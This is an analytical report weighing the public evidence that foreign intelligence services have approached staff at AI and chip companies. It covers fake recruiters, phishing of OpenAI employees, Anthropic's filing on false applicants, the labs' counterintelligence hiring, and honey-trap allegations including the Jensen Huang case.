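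The website of Dustrategy, one of the fake headhunters, carried "case studies" about an AI researcher, a networking specialist and a geopolitical risk analyst. FDD inferred that the company probably wanted to recruit people with such experience. The case studies had disappeared by 18 March. FDD did not cite any job adverts for AI researchers or any AI researchers whom Dustrategy had contacted. Much of the site's code was copied from Kforce, a real staffing company, and FDD did not say whether the case studies were copied too. The network may therefore have been interested in AI researchers, but there is no evidence that it contacted any, at frontier AI companies or elsewhere.

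Hannah Brooks makes a much broader claim in Everhem's *Inside the Secret War for Silicon Valley's Brains*, an undated online article. She writes that Western counterintelligence officials "have identified systematic campaigns" in which fake recruiters approach "mid-level AI researchers" with lucrative offers, consulting work or academic invitations. According to Brooks, conversations about optimisation techniques gradually turn into requests for details of a model's architecture. She names no official, agency, company or target, and cites no document. Searches for her wording turn up no earlier report, speech or court filing that could be the source, so the claim's origin is unknown. An official may have said something similar in private, or someone may have taken the familiar account of fake recruiters approaching government officials and substituted AI researchers. Repetition of the claim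 on other websites adds no support unless one of them gives a source.

First-hand accounts from engineers would be better evidence, but no engineer appears to have publicly described an approach from a fake recruiter working for a foreign state. James Mulvenon has described suspicious LinkedIn requests, but they went to a security consultant, not to someone who builds AI models.

The best-documented contact that used AI as bait targeted policy researchers. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers it linked to China had posed as former US officials and as an Anthropic employee in emails to policy researchers in the United States, then tried to break into their cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). The emails proposed collaborations on AI before directing recipients to websites that stole passwords,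 according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). The campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations.

This case is good evidence of contact, disguise and selection, and Proofpoint's attribution gives some support for state involvement. But the hackers wanted passwords rather than a relationship, and the Anthropic employee was part of the disguise, not a target. A campaign this small, with fewer than ten recipients, would hardly register in a national count, and one aimed at engineers could easily go unnoticed.

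### Who else sends such messages

Most people who receive a suspicious message on a networking site have not been contacted by a spy. The British government's 2022 press release included a University of Portsmouth survey of 1,000 professionals who used LinkedIn or Facebook for networking. Three quarters said they had knowingly received requests from suspicious profiles. That share would amount to millions of people across the country, far more than even the larger MI5 total.

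Fraudsters send many of these messages. Fortune (2026) reported the case of Vanessa Goodman, who works in technology sales and marketing. After she marked herself as open to work on LinkedIn, people pretending to recruit for Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks contacted her there and then emailed her about vacancies. Such scammers may send a link that installs malware, or ask for money for a background check and promise to refund it.

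North Korean hackers use fake recruiters as well. The Register's *LinkedIn was vector for 10,000 hostile state recruiting efforts against Brits* (2021) reported that much of the phishing and targeting on LinkedIn had come from North Korea in recent years. In one common version, the "employer" interviews a software developer and sets a coding test that infects the developer's computer when run. An AI engineer could well be the victim of such a state-backed approach, but the hackers may want cryptocurrency or a way into the network rather than the engineer's knowledge of AI. People who apply for jobs under false identities, as some have at Anthropic, are a separate problem.

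Then there are rival companies and ordinary headhunters, whose messages can look much the same at first. The differences tend to emerge later:

| Sender | Usual aim | Evidence that would point to this sender |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Non-public information, obtained over time | Payment for increasingly sensitive reports, an unnamed client, and servers or accounts linked to a known operation |
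| North Korean hackers | Money or access to a network | An infected file or coding test, with malware or servers known from earlier attacks |
| Fraudsters | Money or personal details | A request for a fee or bank details, and little interest in what the target knows |
| Rival company | Know-how, or the engineer | A real employer, and a payment trail that leads to a business |
| Headhunter | A commission | Confirmation of the vacancy from the company that is hiring |

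The categories can overlap. Thompson's approach to ICIJ began as a consulting offer and led to a suspicious link, and a state can hire a private company to do its recruiting.

Simple checks catch some of these senders. The technology blog Global Nerdy suggests asking recruiters who their contact is at the hiring company, what their formal relationship with it is, and whether they are paid upfront or only if they fill the post. Someone pretending to recruit for Microsoft will struggle to answer, but the questions are less useful against a cover company that claims to be the employer, as RiverMerge did.

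Canadian officials list other warning signs, including a generic consultancy, a thin online presence, a senior title paired with a youthful photograph, and payment from an account with no clear connection to the company. Several of these would also fit a genuine new start-up with young founders, and such companies do try to hire AI engineers.

An engineer who suspects an approach could make it much easier to check by keeping the messages, the company's web address and the details of any account that sent money. FDD traced a LinkedIn job listing to a server and a company in China, using open-source and commercial tools. The same work on a consultancy that had written to an AI engineer could show whether the consultancy was fake and perhaps which country its website came from. Proving that an intelligence service was behind it would probably take more evidence, such as payment records or a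 confession like Yeo's.

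## What have the AI companies themselves disclosed?

No frontier AI company appears to have said publicly that a foreign intelligence service tried to recruit one of its employees. The companies should know more about such approaches than outside researchers do, because an engineer who gets a suspicious message from a supposed headhunter would probably tell the company's security team first. Anthropic has told investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities, and OpenAI has said that a group with apparent ties to China sent malicious emails to its staff. Most of the other information comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, mainly about training, locks and guards.

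### False applicants at Anthropic

Companies must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October, about three weeks before its shares were listed. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the company as saying it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. According to Constantin, the company also warns in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

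Investors can sue over a false claim in a registration statement, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent impostors, so readers can safely believe that people applied under false identities. In that sentence, Anthropic does not say how many there were, where they came from or whether it hired any of them.

It also does not describe an intelligence approach, since the applicants did not yet work at Anthropic. They may not have worked for an intelligence service either. North Korean IT workers often want the salary, which helps fund their government, and other impostors may be hiding a bad reference or that they have no work permit.

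Anthropic names no state in its sentence about false applicants, though it does blame one elsewhere in the filing. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's guide to the passages on China, reports that Anthropic said it had determined with "high confidence" in September 2025 that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic may not know who sent the false applicants, or they may have had nothing in common.

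The warning about pressure on staff is weaker evidence because it describes only what might happen. Lawyers put many such warnings into a registration statement because a company is safer if it has mentioned a danger. CBS News reported the length of Anthropic's list in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". A list that long could well include pressure on employees even if nobody at Anthropic had ever experienced it.

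Still, the word "could" is slight evidence that Anthropic knows of no serious success by a foreign service. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let investors pursue a lawsuit against Facebook over filings that had presented the misuse of user data as only a possibility when it had already happened. If Anthropic knew that a foreign service had pressured an employee into handing over something valuable, its lawyers would have had good reason to avoid writing as though this had never occurred. The wording is almost no evidence about failed attempts, because investors would lose nothing by not hearing about an approach that an engineer had turned down.

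### Malicious emails to OpenAI staff

In October 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user earlier that year and sent customer support emails to its employees. The attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data out of the company, according to *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024). OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes.

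SweetSpecter's emails were phishing rather than recruitment, and an employee who opened the file might never have known what it did. But the group disguised itself and targeted OpenAI's staff, which is better evidence of interest in an AI company than a former official's guess about what Chinese intelligence would want. It is harder to show that a state was behind the emails. A group may operate from China without working for the government, and the Chinese government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. OpenAI could also block the emails without establishing who employed the hackers.

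Other statements on the record are too general to test. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and defended itself against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). "Targeted" could mean anything from automated password guessing to a year spent cultivating an employee. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin. It did not say what had prompted these measures.

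### What reporters learned about training and security

In October 2026, the same week prosecutors announced the arrest of the OpenAI engineer, The Wall Street Journal reported on how AI companies were preparing staff for spies. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) summarised the report. OpenAI's security briefings reportedly include the story of Russian operatives who sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. Staff at leading AI companies also have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards so that cleaners cannot pass on what was written.

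The champagne story concerns diplomats, but that choice of example does little to show whether OpenAI has had a similar case involving one of its own researchers. If it had, the trainers might have used that case instead, or they might have kept quiet to protect a colleague.

The Korea Daily does not say who told the Journal about the briefings, and it misspells the arrested engineer's name, so its details warrant some caution. The German news agency dpa-AFX carried the same warning in *Presse* (2026), which attributes it to a newspaper report. Both articles are probably repeating the Journal's report rather than independently confirming it.

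A year earlier, a report had explained more clearly why OpenAI was changing its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, an excerpt from that 2025 report, says that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive information, introduced biometric checks at its offices and tightened its vetting of staff. The information came from "several people close to" the company, who said that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

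OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. One person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". Distillation requires no insider, and the excerpt does not mention an approach to an employee, although the headline's phrase "foreign spying threats" may suggest one.

The Financial Times returned to the subject in November 2026, reporting that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, employees outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Constantin, who summarised the article for The Next Web, writes that the newspaper cited one person familiar with each company's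 plans. Such a person can know what security measures a company has taken without knowing why it took them.

Some of the hiring is public. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became the company's head of corporate security in August 2025. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

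*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired nine people for less senior counterintelligence jobs in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Reuters compiled these figures from data supplied by Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment.

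These estimates come from an outside firm, and the companies have not published their own figures. The estimates depend on which jobs count as counterintelligence. For example, Ma mentions a vacancy at Anthropic for a threat-intelligence security engineer, but people with that title often study hackers and may never deal with a suspicious consultant. The figures also don't account for the companies' growth. A company that doubles its staff would probably hire more people to protect them even if each employee was no more likely to be approached than before.

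### Why a company might add guards

Most of the reported precautions would make sense even if foreign spies had never approached the companies' staff. Such approaches may still be part of the reason the companies are hiring former spies. A security team that had just dealt with a fake recruiter would want more investigators and better training, and it might not tell anyone why.

| Reported precaution | Problem it mainly addresses |
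|---|---|
| Honey-trap training at OpenAI | Romantic or sexual approaches to staff |
| Staff in "internal risk" jobs at Anthropic | Employees who misuse their access, for whatever reason |
| Approval by several employees before anyone opens core datasets at Anthropic | One dishonest employee, or a stolen account |
| Biometric checks and turnstiles at OpenAI | People entering areas where they have no business |
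| A closed building at Meta | Leaks to other teams, rivals or the press, as well as spying |
| Privacy screens and clean whiteboards | Strangers who can read something without anyone's help |

The honey-trap training is the most relevant of these precautions because it is the only one that deals specifically with approaches to staff. But it is also among the cheapest, since a security officer can provide it in an afternoon, so it is not strong evidence that anyone at OpenAI has encountered a honey trap.

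Some precautions came before the current alarm. Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, to look for suspicious patterns in what employees do and which documents they open, The Korea Daily reports. At OpenAI, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, one person told Reuters. Publicity around the engineer's arrest cannot have been the reason, because prosecutors didn't announce it until October. Sottiaux could have been responding to an undisclosed earlier incident or to the years of staff complaints that Reuters described in the same article.

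Companies may have done much of their counterintelligence hiring in anticipation of approaches, without having seen any, because the staff cost so little compared with what they protect. Most of the counterintelligence salaries in Revelio's data fall between $200,000 and $500,000. Even at the top of that range, Anthropic's 33 hires in 2026 would cost $16.5 million a year in salaries, and Mowshowitz puts the company's funds at $131 billion. As an invented example, suppose that losing its best training methods to a competitor would cost Anthropic $5 billion. The 33 hires would then be worth their pay if they lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by a third of a percentage point.

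The companies' view of what they have to lose has also changed. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* records that in mid-2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest technology. By October 2026, according to Zhou, Anthropic's filing described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Amodei was talking about harm to society, not value to a foreign state, but a company whose models have become much more powerful has more to protect on either measure.

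AI companies also have reason to keep secrets from rivals, which want much the same know-how as spies do. Anthropic mentioned competitors alongside states when it warned about pressure on staff. Meta is probably worried about gossip as well as foreign agents, since its rule makes even senior vice-presidents ask permission to enter a building.

Legal obligations and government pressure can also lead companies to tighten security. Under US export controls, a company may need a licence before it lets employees of certain nationalities see some technology or source code, even inside the United States. Zhou reports that Anthropic mentions this in its filing and admits that its compliance measures have not always worked. Separate areas and access lists would help Anthropic comply even if no spy had ever contacted its staff. In 2024, US authorities warned technology start-ups that China and other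 adversaries were trying harder to obtain their data. By June 2026, the White House was offering to help AI companies vet their personnel.

Investors may want the same precautions, because a company preparing to sell shares has to convince them that its most valuable property is safe. Having a former deputy director of the CIA on an advisory council helps reassure them. But extra security checks can also make a share offering harder by slowing down research. Reuters reported both pressures at OpenAI. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, a company could have known of several intelligence approaches and still delayed precautions such as turnstiles.

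### What OpenAI kept quiet

Companies can also keep real incidents private for a long time. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told staff at a meeting that April. The public learned of it only in July 2024, when The New York Times published a report, republished by The Star, that cited two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

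The two people also said that the executives did not disclose the breach because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security, and they did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but "no known ties" can mean either that someone looked carefully and found none or that nobody was able to look. OpenAI did not ask the government for help. The incident led an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to write to the board about the danger of foreign theft.

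Nothing in the report suggests that the hacker tried to recruit anyone, so the breach is useful mainly as evidence of how long an incident at an AI company can stay private. Executives had told a room full of employees about the breach, and it still took 15 months to reach a newspaper. An approach known only to an engineer and two investigators could stay private for much longer. An approach such as a consultant taking an engineer to dinner would also fall outside the disclosure standard that OpenAI's executives reportedly applied, because no customer information is stolen. The executives might at least have called the FBI about a contact that clearly came from a foreign state, but that would not have made it public.

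Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November 2026 that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's security before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The employees went to senior executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. According to AsiaOne, they argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily.

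Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it. They also worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one does not contain the model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

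Loose access controls make recruitment easier. A foreign service seeking a training method is more likely to find someone in debt or angry with a manager if several hundred engineers can open the relevant files than if only six researchers understand the method. Both Twitter employees in the Saudi case had access their jobs didn't require.

But none of the five is reported to have described an approach. They saw an opportunity for spies, and it is reasonable to think that spies would notice it too, but that is an inference about what could happen. Reuters did not name the five, and people whose warnings management ignored have some reason to present the danger as serious. DePue made a similar complaint under his own name, but he too was writing about priorities rather than a particular contact.

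### Reasons to disclose an approach, and reasons not to

Disclosing an approach can benefit a company. OpenAI's account of SweetSpecter made its defences look good because the company had blocked the emails, and it appeared in a report on how OpenAI was shutting down accounts linked to China and Iran. Disclosure can also warn other companies, persuade employees to take training seriously, and support requests for government help or for tougher treatment of Chinese competitors. These benefits give a company some reason to make a suspicious contact sound more like espionage than the evidence supports.

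For most approaches, though, companies probably have stronger reasons not to disclose them. Announcing an approach might embarrass the employee who reported it, make colleagues less willing to report the next one, or spoil an FBI investigation. It might also cast suspicion on everyone who shares the employee's nationality. The companies depend on foreign researchers and, as The Star notes of OpenAI, cannot legally refuse to employ people because of where they come from. Customers and investors would also ask what the employee had given away, and the company might be unable to answer.

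The law seldom requires companies to disclose approaches to their staff. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. OpenAI was not listed, and the rule would not cover an approach such as a dinner invitation anyway. Anthropic's registration statement included one admission, about false applicants, which suggests that legal liability can prompt disclosure. But a registration statement has to cover only what investors need to know, and they can value the company without knowing how many engineers have heard from a dubious consultancy.

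No frontier AI company appears to publish a count of suspected approaches to its staff. A total alone would be hard to interpret, since a company that trains people to report every odd LinkedIn message would record more approaches than one that does not. The count would be more informative if the company also disclosed how many employees it had, what it counted as an approach, and in how many cases the FBI or another agency had confirmed a foreign state's involvement.

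## What do the accounts of romantic and social approaches show?

The most relevant public account of an approach to someone who builds AI comes from a Google engineer who spoke anonymously to The New York Times for a report published in December 2026. His description of an odd encounter with a woman is credible. He later heard that she was most likely a spy, but nobody has published the grounds for that view. Two better-known stories, one about "sex warfare" in Silicon Valley and the other about the head of Nvidia, have less to do with staff at frontier AI companies than their headlines suggest.

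### A stranger at the gym

The engineer works in Google's AI division. Earlier in 2026 a woman approached him at an Equinox gym in New York, according to IANS's summary of the newspaper's report. She told him she came from a small California town near his own, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team. Someone, presumably on that team, later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

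There is good reason to believe that the engineer and the woman met. He was describing his own experience, told his employer about it, and had little to gain from an anonymous interview. IANS doesn't say who the second person was, so it's unclear how much they add. Someone who saw the woman at the gym would be an independent witness. A friend who heard the story from the engineer could confirm only that he had told it before, and a member of the security team could confirm that he had reported it and what the team concluded.

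The hometown claim is the most suspicious detail and probably the easiest to check. A shared hometown gives a stranger a reason to keep talking, and a spy could invent one from an engineer's online profile, which may well show where he went to school. If the security team found that the woman had never lived near that town, she was hiding who she was. But people from the same part of California do run into each other in New York, and the published account does not mention a check. The hotel suggests the engineer was only visiting the city, so a spy who had picked him out in advance would have needed to know his travel plans or follow him. That is possible, but it makes a chance meeting somewhat more plausible than it would be at a gym he used every week.

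The evidence that a foreign state was involved is harder to judge. Google's security team may have known far more than it told the engineer. Several employees might have described the same woman, or the FBI might have recognised her name, and either would be strong evidence. Or the team might have relied only on the encounter's resemblance to examples in its own training. "Most likely a spy" would fit any of these cases. Nobody has named a country, and she could have been spying for a company, since the newspaper listed corporate competitors among those after the AI companies' secrets.

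It is also unclear whether she chose him deliberately and, if so, why. She is not reported to have asked about his work, or for anything except lunch, though an engineer in Google's AI division is an obvious target for anyone who wants to know how Google trains its models. Whether this was a honey trap is uncertain too, because an invitation to lunch can be romantic, friendly or professional, and the engineer stopped the contact, or at least reported it, before her purpose became clear.

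### An increase without a starting number

According to the same newspaper report, a member of Google's security team thought that suspected honey-trap incidents had nearly doubled over the last year. Other outlets are likely to quote this estimate more often than the engineer's story, but IANS gives no figure for either year and does not make clear whether the estimate covered only Google.

Without a starting number, we can't tell whether the increase was large or trivial. As an invented example, suppose the team recorded four suspected incidents in the first year and seven in the second. If each incident had been equally likely to fall in either year, there would be a 27% chance of at least seven falling in the second, so the rise could be random variation. With 40 incidents followed by 70, the chance of at least 70 falling in the second year would be less than 1%, and random variation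 would be a poor explanation.

Even a large increase in suspected incidents might not mean there were more spies. Companies gave their staff more warnings during the year, so people could have reported encounters they would once have forgotten. The estimate also appeared weeks after the arrest of the OpenAI engineer and the first reports about Nvidia, when staff would have been more suspicious of friendly strangers than usual. Still, someone on the security team is better placed than an outsider to notice a real increase, and may have seen one.

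The estimate does little to corroborate the engineer's story, because both the judgment about the woman and the count of suspected incidents presumably come from Google's security team. If the team labels people as spies too readily, both will be wrong.

### "Sex warfare" in Silicon Valley

A year earlier, in October 2025, The Times of London had reported that China and Russia were using seduction against American technology workers. Its main named source was James Mulvenon, the chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, which assesses risks for American companies investing in China. TechSpot quotes him as saying he was getting "an enormous number of very sophisticated LinkedIn requests" from the same type of young Chinese woman. He also described two uninvited Chinese women who tried to enter a Pamir conference in Virginia on the risks of Chinese investment. Security turned them away,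 but they knew all about the event.

Mulvenon's account of the LinkedIn requests is first-hand and on the record. It is easy to believe that he received them, but he has not shown publicly who sent them. Fraudsters also use photographs of attractive young women, and someone running a hundred fake profiles from one template would produce the similarity he noticed. Chinese intelligence could also have sent the requests, since it would have reason to be interested in a man who has studied espionage for three decades and advises companies on China. But that interest would have nothing to do with building AI models.

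Mulvenon's account of the conference incident is less clearly first-hand, since he may have heard about it from the guards. The women could have been spies, but they could also have been investors, journalists or students who had read about the event and wanted to get in. He called the episode strange, but nobody is reported to have identified the women or established what they wanted, and turning them away removed a chance to learn more. The conference was about investment, so even a proven attempt to spy on it would not be an approach to AI staff.

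An unnamed former counterintelligence officer told the newspaper the most dramatic story, about a Russian woman who married an American aerospace engineer while secretly collecting intelligence. According to Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*, she attended a modelling academy in her twenties and then a "soft power" school, disappeared for about a decade, and reappeared in the United States as a cryptocurrency expert. The officer said her husband "had no idea".

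If the story is true, it passes three of the four tests, because a Russian service used a disguised relationship to reach someone because of his work. It fails the fourth because that work was in aerospace. The officer was not the person she approached, and may have known the case from an investigation or only from colleagues. The account includes no name, date or court case that a reader could look up. The officer called the tactic "so prevalent" but described only one marriage, though he may have known of others that he could not discuss. He now advises Silicon Valley founders on screening foreign investors, and prospective clients who believed him would have more reason to hire him.

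The rest of the article dealt mostly with other ways of getting technology. One example was Klaus Pflugbeil, who went to prison for trying to sell stolen Tesla battery secrets. He had worked for a manufacturer that Tesla later bought, and nothing in either retelling suggests that anyone was seduced. Another was Chinese start-up competitions, whose entrants may have to share business plans. Neither example is evidence of sexual or romantic approaches, and neither involves someone at a frontier AI company.

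Other outlets made the claims sound more certain. TechSpot attributed them to "sources speaking with" The Times. Ynetnews wrote that the newspaper's investigation "has revealed" that Chinese and Russian agencies were using women to spy on American tech workers, though it later said that the newspaper had interviewed five US intelligence experts. Those experts may be right, but quoting them does not confirm their claims. Both outlets relied on the Times article, so neither adds independent evidence.

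### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The allegations about Nvidia involve a more important target and a stronger claim about a foreign state. Nvidia makes chips used to train AI models. It is not a frontier AI company in the sense used here, but its chief executive knows a great deal about what those companies are buying. Reporters have written that he had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. The same reporters say US officials believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset. She has not been convicted of anything, and no prosecutor appears to have charged her.

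The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) described the acquaintance more than a year before the hearings in Congress. It reported that a Megaspeed executive had socialised with Jensen Huang, and opened with a night in June 2024 when Huang entertained major Asian customers at a bar in Taipei. The concern then was smuggling, and more than half a dozen anonymous sources, including current and former officials, told the newspaper that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get around US export controls. Singapore police confirmed on the record that they were also investigating the company for possible breaches of local law.

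On 29 October 2026, the newspaper reported that American officials "had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026). It said that officials had learned how close she was to Jensen Huang by watching her, and that President Trump had been briefed on this about a year earlier and chose not to act. Its sources were people briefed on the surveillance, who wanted anonymity because the findings were classified, as well as other officials, executives and analysts.

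This is better evidence of a foreign state's involvement than anything in the gym story or the "sex warfare" article. The conclusion reportedly came from intelligence agencies that had her under surveillance, and it was specific enough to reach the president. But people who attended a briefing know what the agencies concluded and may know little about how they reached that conclusion. If five of them describe the same briefing, it very likely took place, but their accounts are not five independent pieces of evidence for the agencies' conclusion.

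In a further press report in early November, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*, Moon (2026) relayed that the agency was China's counterpart to the CIA and that US officials described a romantic involvement. These details make the allegation more precise, but they would corroborate it only if they came from people who had not relied on the same surveillance. This is hard to tell when the sources are anonymous.

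### What the House chairmen added

On 5 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to brief them in private. The press release, Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), called Alice Huang "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset". The words "publicly reported" were accurate, since a newspaper had reported it, but the full headline left them out and referred to Jensen Huang's "Ties to Chinese Intelligence Asset".

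The chairmen gave "recent reports" as their reason for concern. *Key Republicans seek briefing from Nvidia CEO over Chinese spy allegations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes the letter, which Reuters saw, as a request to discuss a news report. A week later, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) again began with reports that "continue to come to light". On 18 November, Brett Guthrie, the chairman of another committee, wrote more cautiously of an "alleged Chinese intelligence asset" in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. He too cited recent reporting.

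| Date in 2026 | Source | Description of Alice Huang | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times, quoted by Slashdot | US officials "had concluded" that she was an asset | Anonymous people briefed on surveillance |
| 5 November | Three House chairmen | "publicly reported" asset | "Recent reports" |
| 7 November | Moon | A recruit of China's main intelligence agency | A press report and US officials |
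| 18 November | Guthrie | "alleged" asset | "Recent reporting" |

One of the chairmen, Rick Crawford, leads the House Intelligence Committee and might have been able to see the classified findings. He could have written "publicly reported" because he had seen them and was not allowed to confirm them, or because he had only read press reports. The wording fits both possibilities about equally well, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence that she was an asset. Still, three senior members of Congress took the allegation seriously enough to demand answers.

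### The denials and the testimony

The Chinese government first responded the day after the report, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "baseless" and a smear, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). Megaspeed told The New York Times that its "current leadership" had hired outside lawyers to investigate. Neither the company nor Alice Huang replied to ABC News, so her side is largely missing from these accounts.

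Nvidia at first described the contact as ordinary business. Its chief executive talks to thousands of customers a year, the company said, and his dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected". On 8 November Jensen Huang sent staff an email, published as NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, in which he admitted being unfaithful to his wife. He did not name anyone. He added that the board had begun an independent investigation into the national security concerns. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported his resignation four days later, but he was chief executive again by the time he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

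In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and "did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy" during their interactions. He also says he never received a defensive briefing about her, meaning a warning from the US government that she might be a threat.

Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so this carries more weight than a press statement. But his belief at the time is weak evidence of whether she was an asset, because cultivation works only while the target trusts the person. He can also be right that he gave her nothing confidential even if she reported on him. How a chief executive feels about a trade deal, or what he expects the president to do next, is not a trade secret, but a foreign government might value it more than a chip design. The original report raised that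 possibility because he advised Trump, and left open whether she had learned anything about Nvidia.

It is more puzzling that officials did not warn him. If they thought a Chinese asset was close to the head of the world's most important chip company, they would normally want him to know. Their silence is slight evidence that they were less certain than the report suggests. But the report also contains another explanation, which is that the surveillance was continuing and he might have revealed it by changing how he treated her.

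At the hearing, senators from both parties pressed Huang mostly on chips. *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some accused him of lying about sales in China, while others asked about the relationship. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She is right about export controls, but the relationship matters a good deal to the question of intelligence approaches, and how and why it began matters most.

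The contact is beyond dispute, because Nvidia acknowledged it and Jensen Huang discussed it in his testimony. The other three tests depend heavily on the classified findings. If the agencies are right that she was passing information to Beijing, then a foreign state was involved and she concealed it from him. That would not prove that China sent her to him, since Megaspeed was a real customer and its executives had ordinary reasons to meet Nvidia's. Chinese intelligence could have targeted him from the start and directed her to get close to him, or it could have recruited her because she already knew him.

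The same uncertainty affects the term "honey trap". CBS News' *Honey traps* (2026) said that he was "allegedly duped" by one, but the term fits only if the relationship began for the purpose of espionage. Even if his partner was an asset, the relationship could have begun as a romance that Beijing took advantage of later. The published accounts do not establish whether the romance or the espionage came first.

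### A student and a founder

First-hand accounts from people outside the large companies are also rare, and the two clearest do not involve AI work. In May 2025 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reported on a student it called Anna, who was researching China. A man using the name Charles Chen contacted her on social media, asked whether she spoke Mandarin, urged her to visit Beijing and offered to pay for the trip. He had no connection with Stanford, but he had posed as a student there for years and had approached several other students, nearly all of them women working on China.

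That is strong evidence that Chen contacted people and disguised who he was, and the pattern of targets suggests that he chose them for their research. Experts who helped Anna thought he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security, but the newspaper did not publish proof. Anna's story is better documented than the newspaper's broader claims about Chinese information gathering at Stanford, which draw heavily on anonymous sources. However, Chen apparently took an interest in her because of her knowledge of China.

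The other account in the "sex warfare" article came from the head of a Silicon Valley biotech company who entered a Chinese start-up competition. Ynetnews reports that he had to wear a microphone while officials watched from the back of the room. His company won $50,000, which the organisers wired to his personal account. He was openly in contact with a foreign government's representatives, and the payment looks odd enough to justify suspicion. But nobody pretended to be a friend or a lover, and his company did not make AI models.

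### Suspicion based on sex or ethnicity

The biotech founder's story also shows the harm suspicion can do. US authorities froze his federal funding shortly afterwards, and he had to dissolve the company. He suspected the freeze happened because the company had disclosed "Asian investors". He may be wrong, since the competition and the payment could also explain it. If he is right, officials treated the investors' origin as a warning sign in itself.

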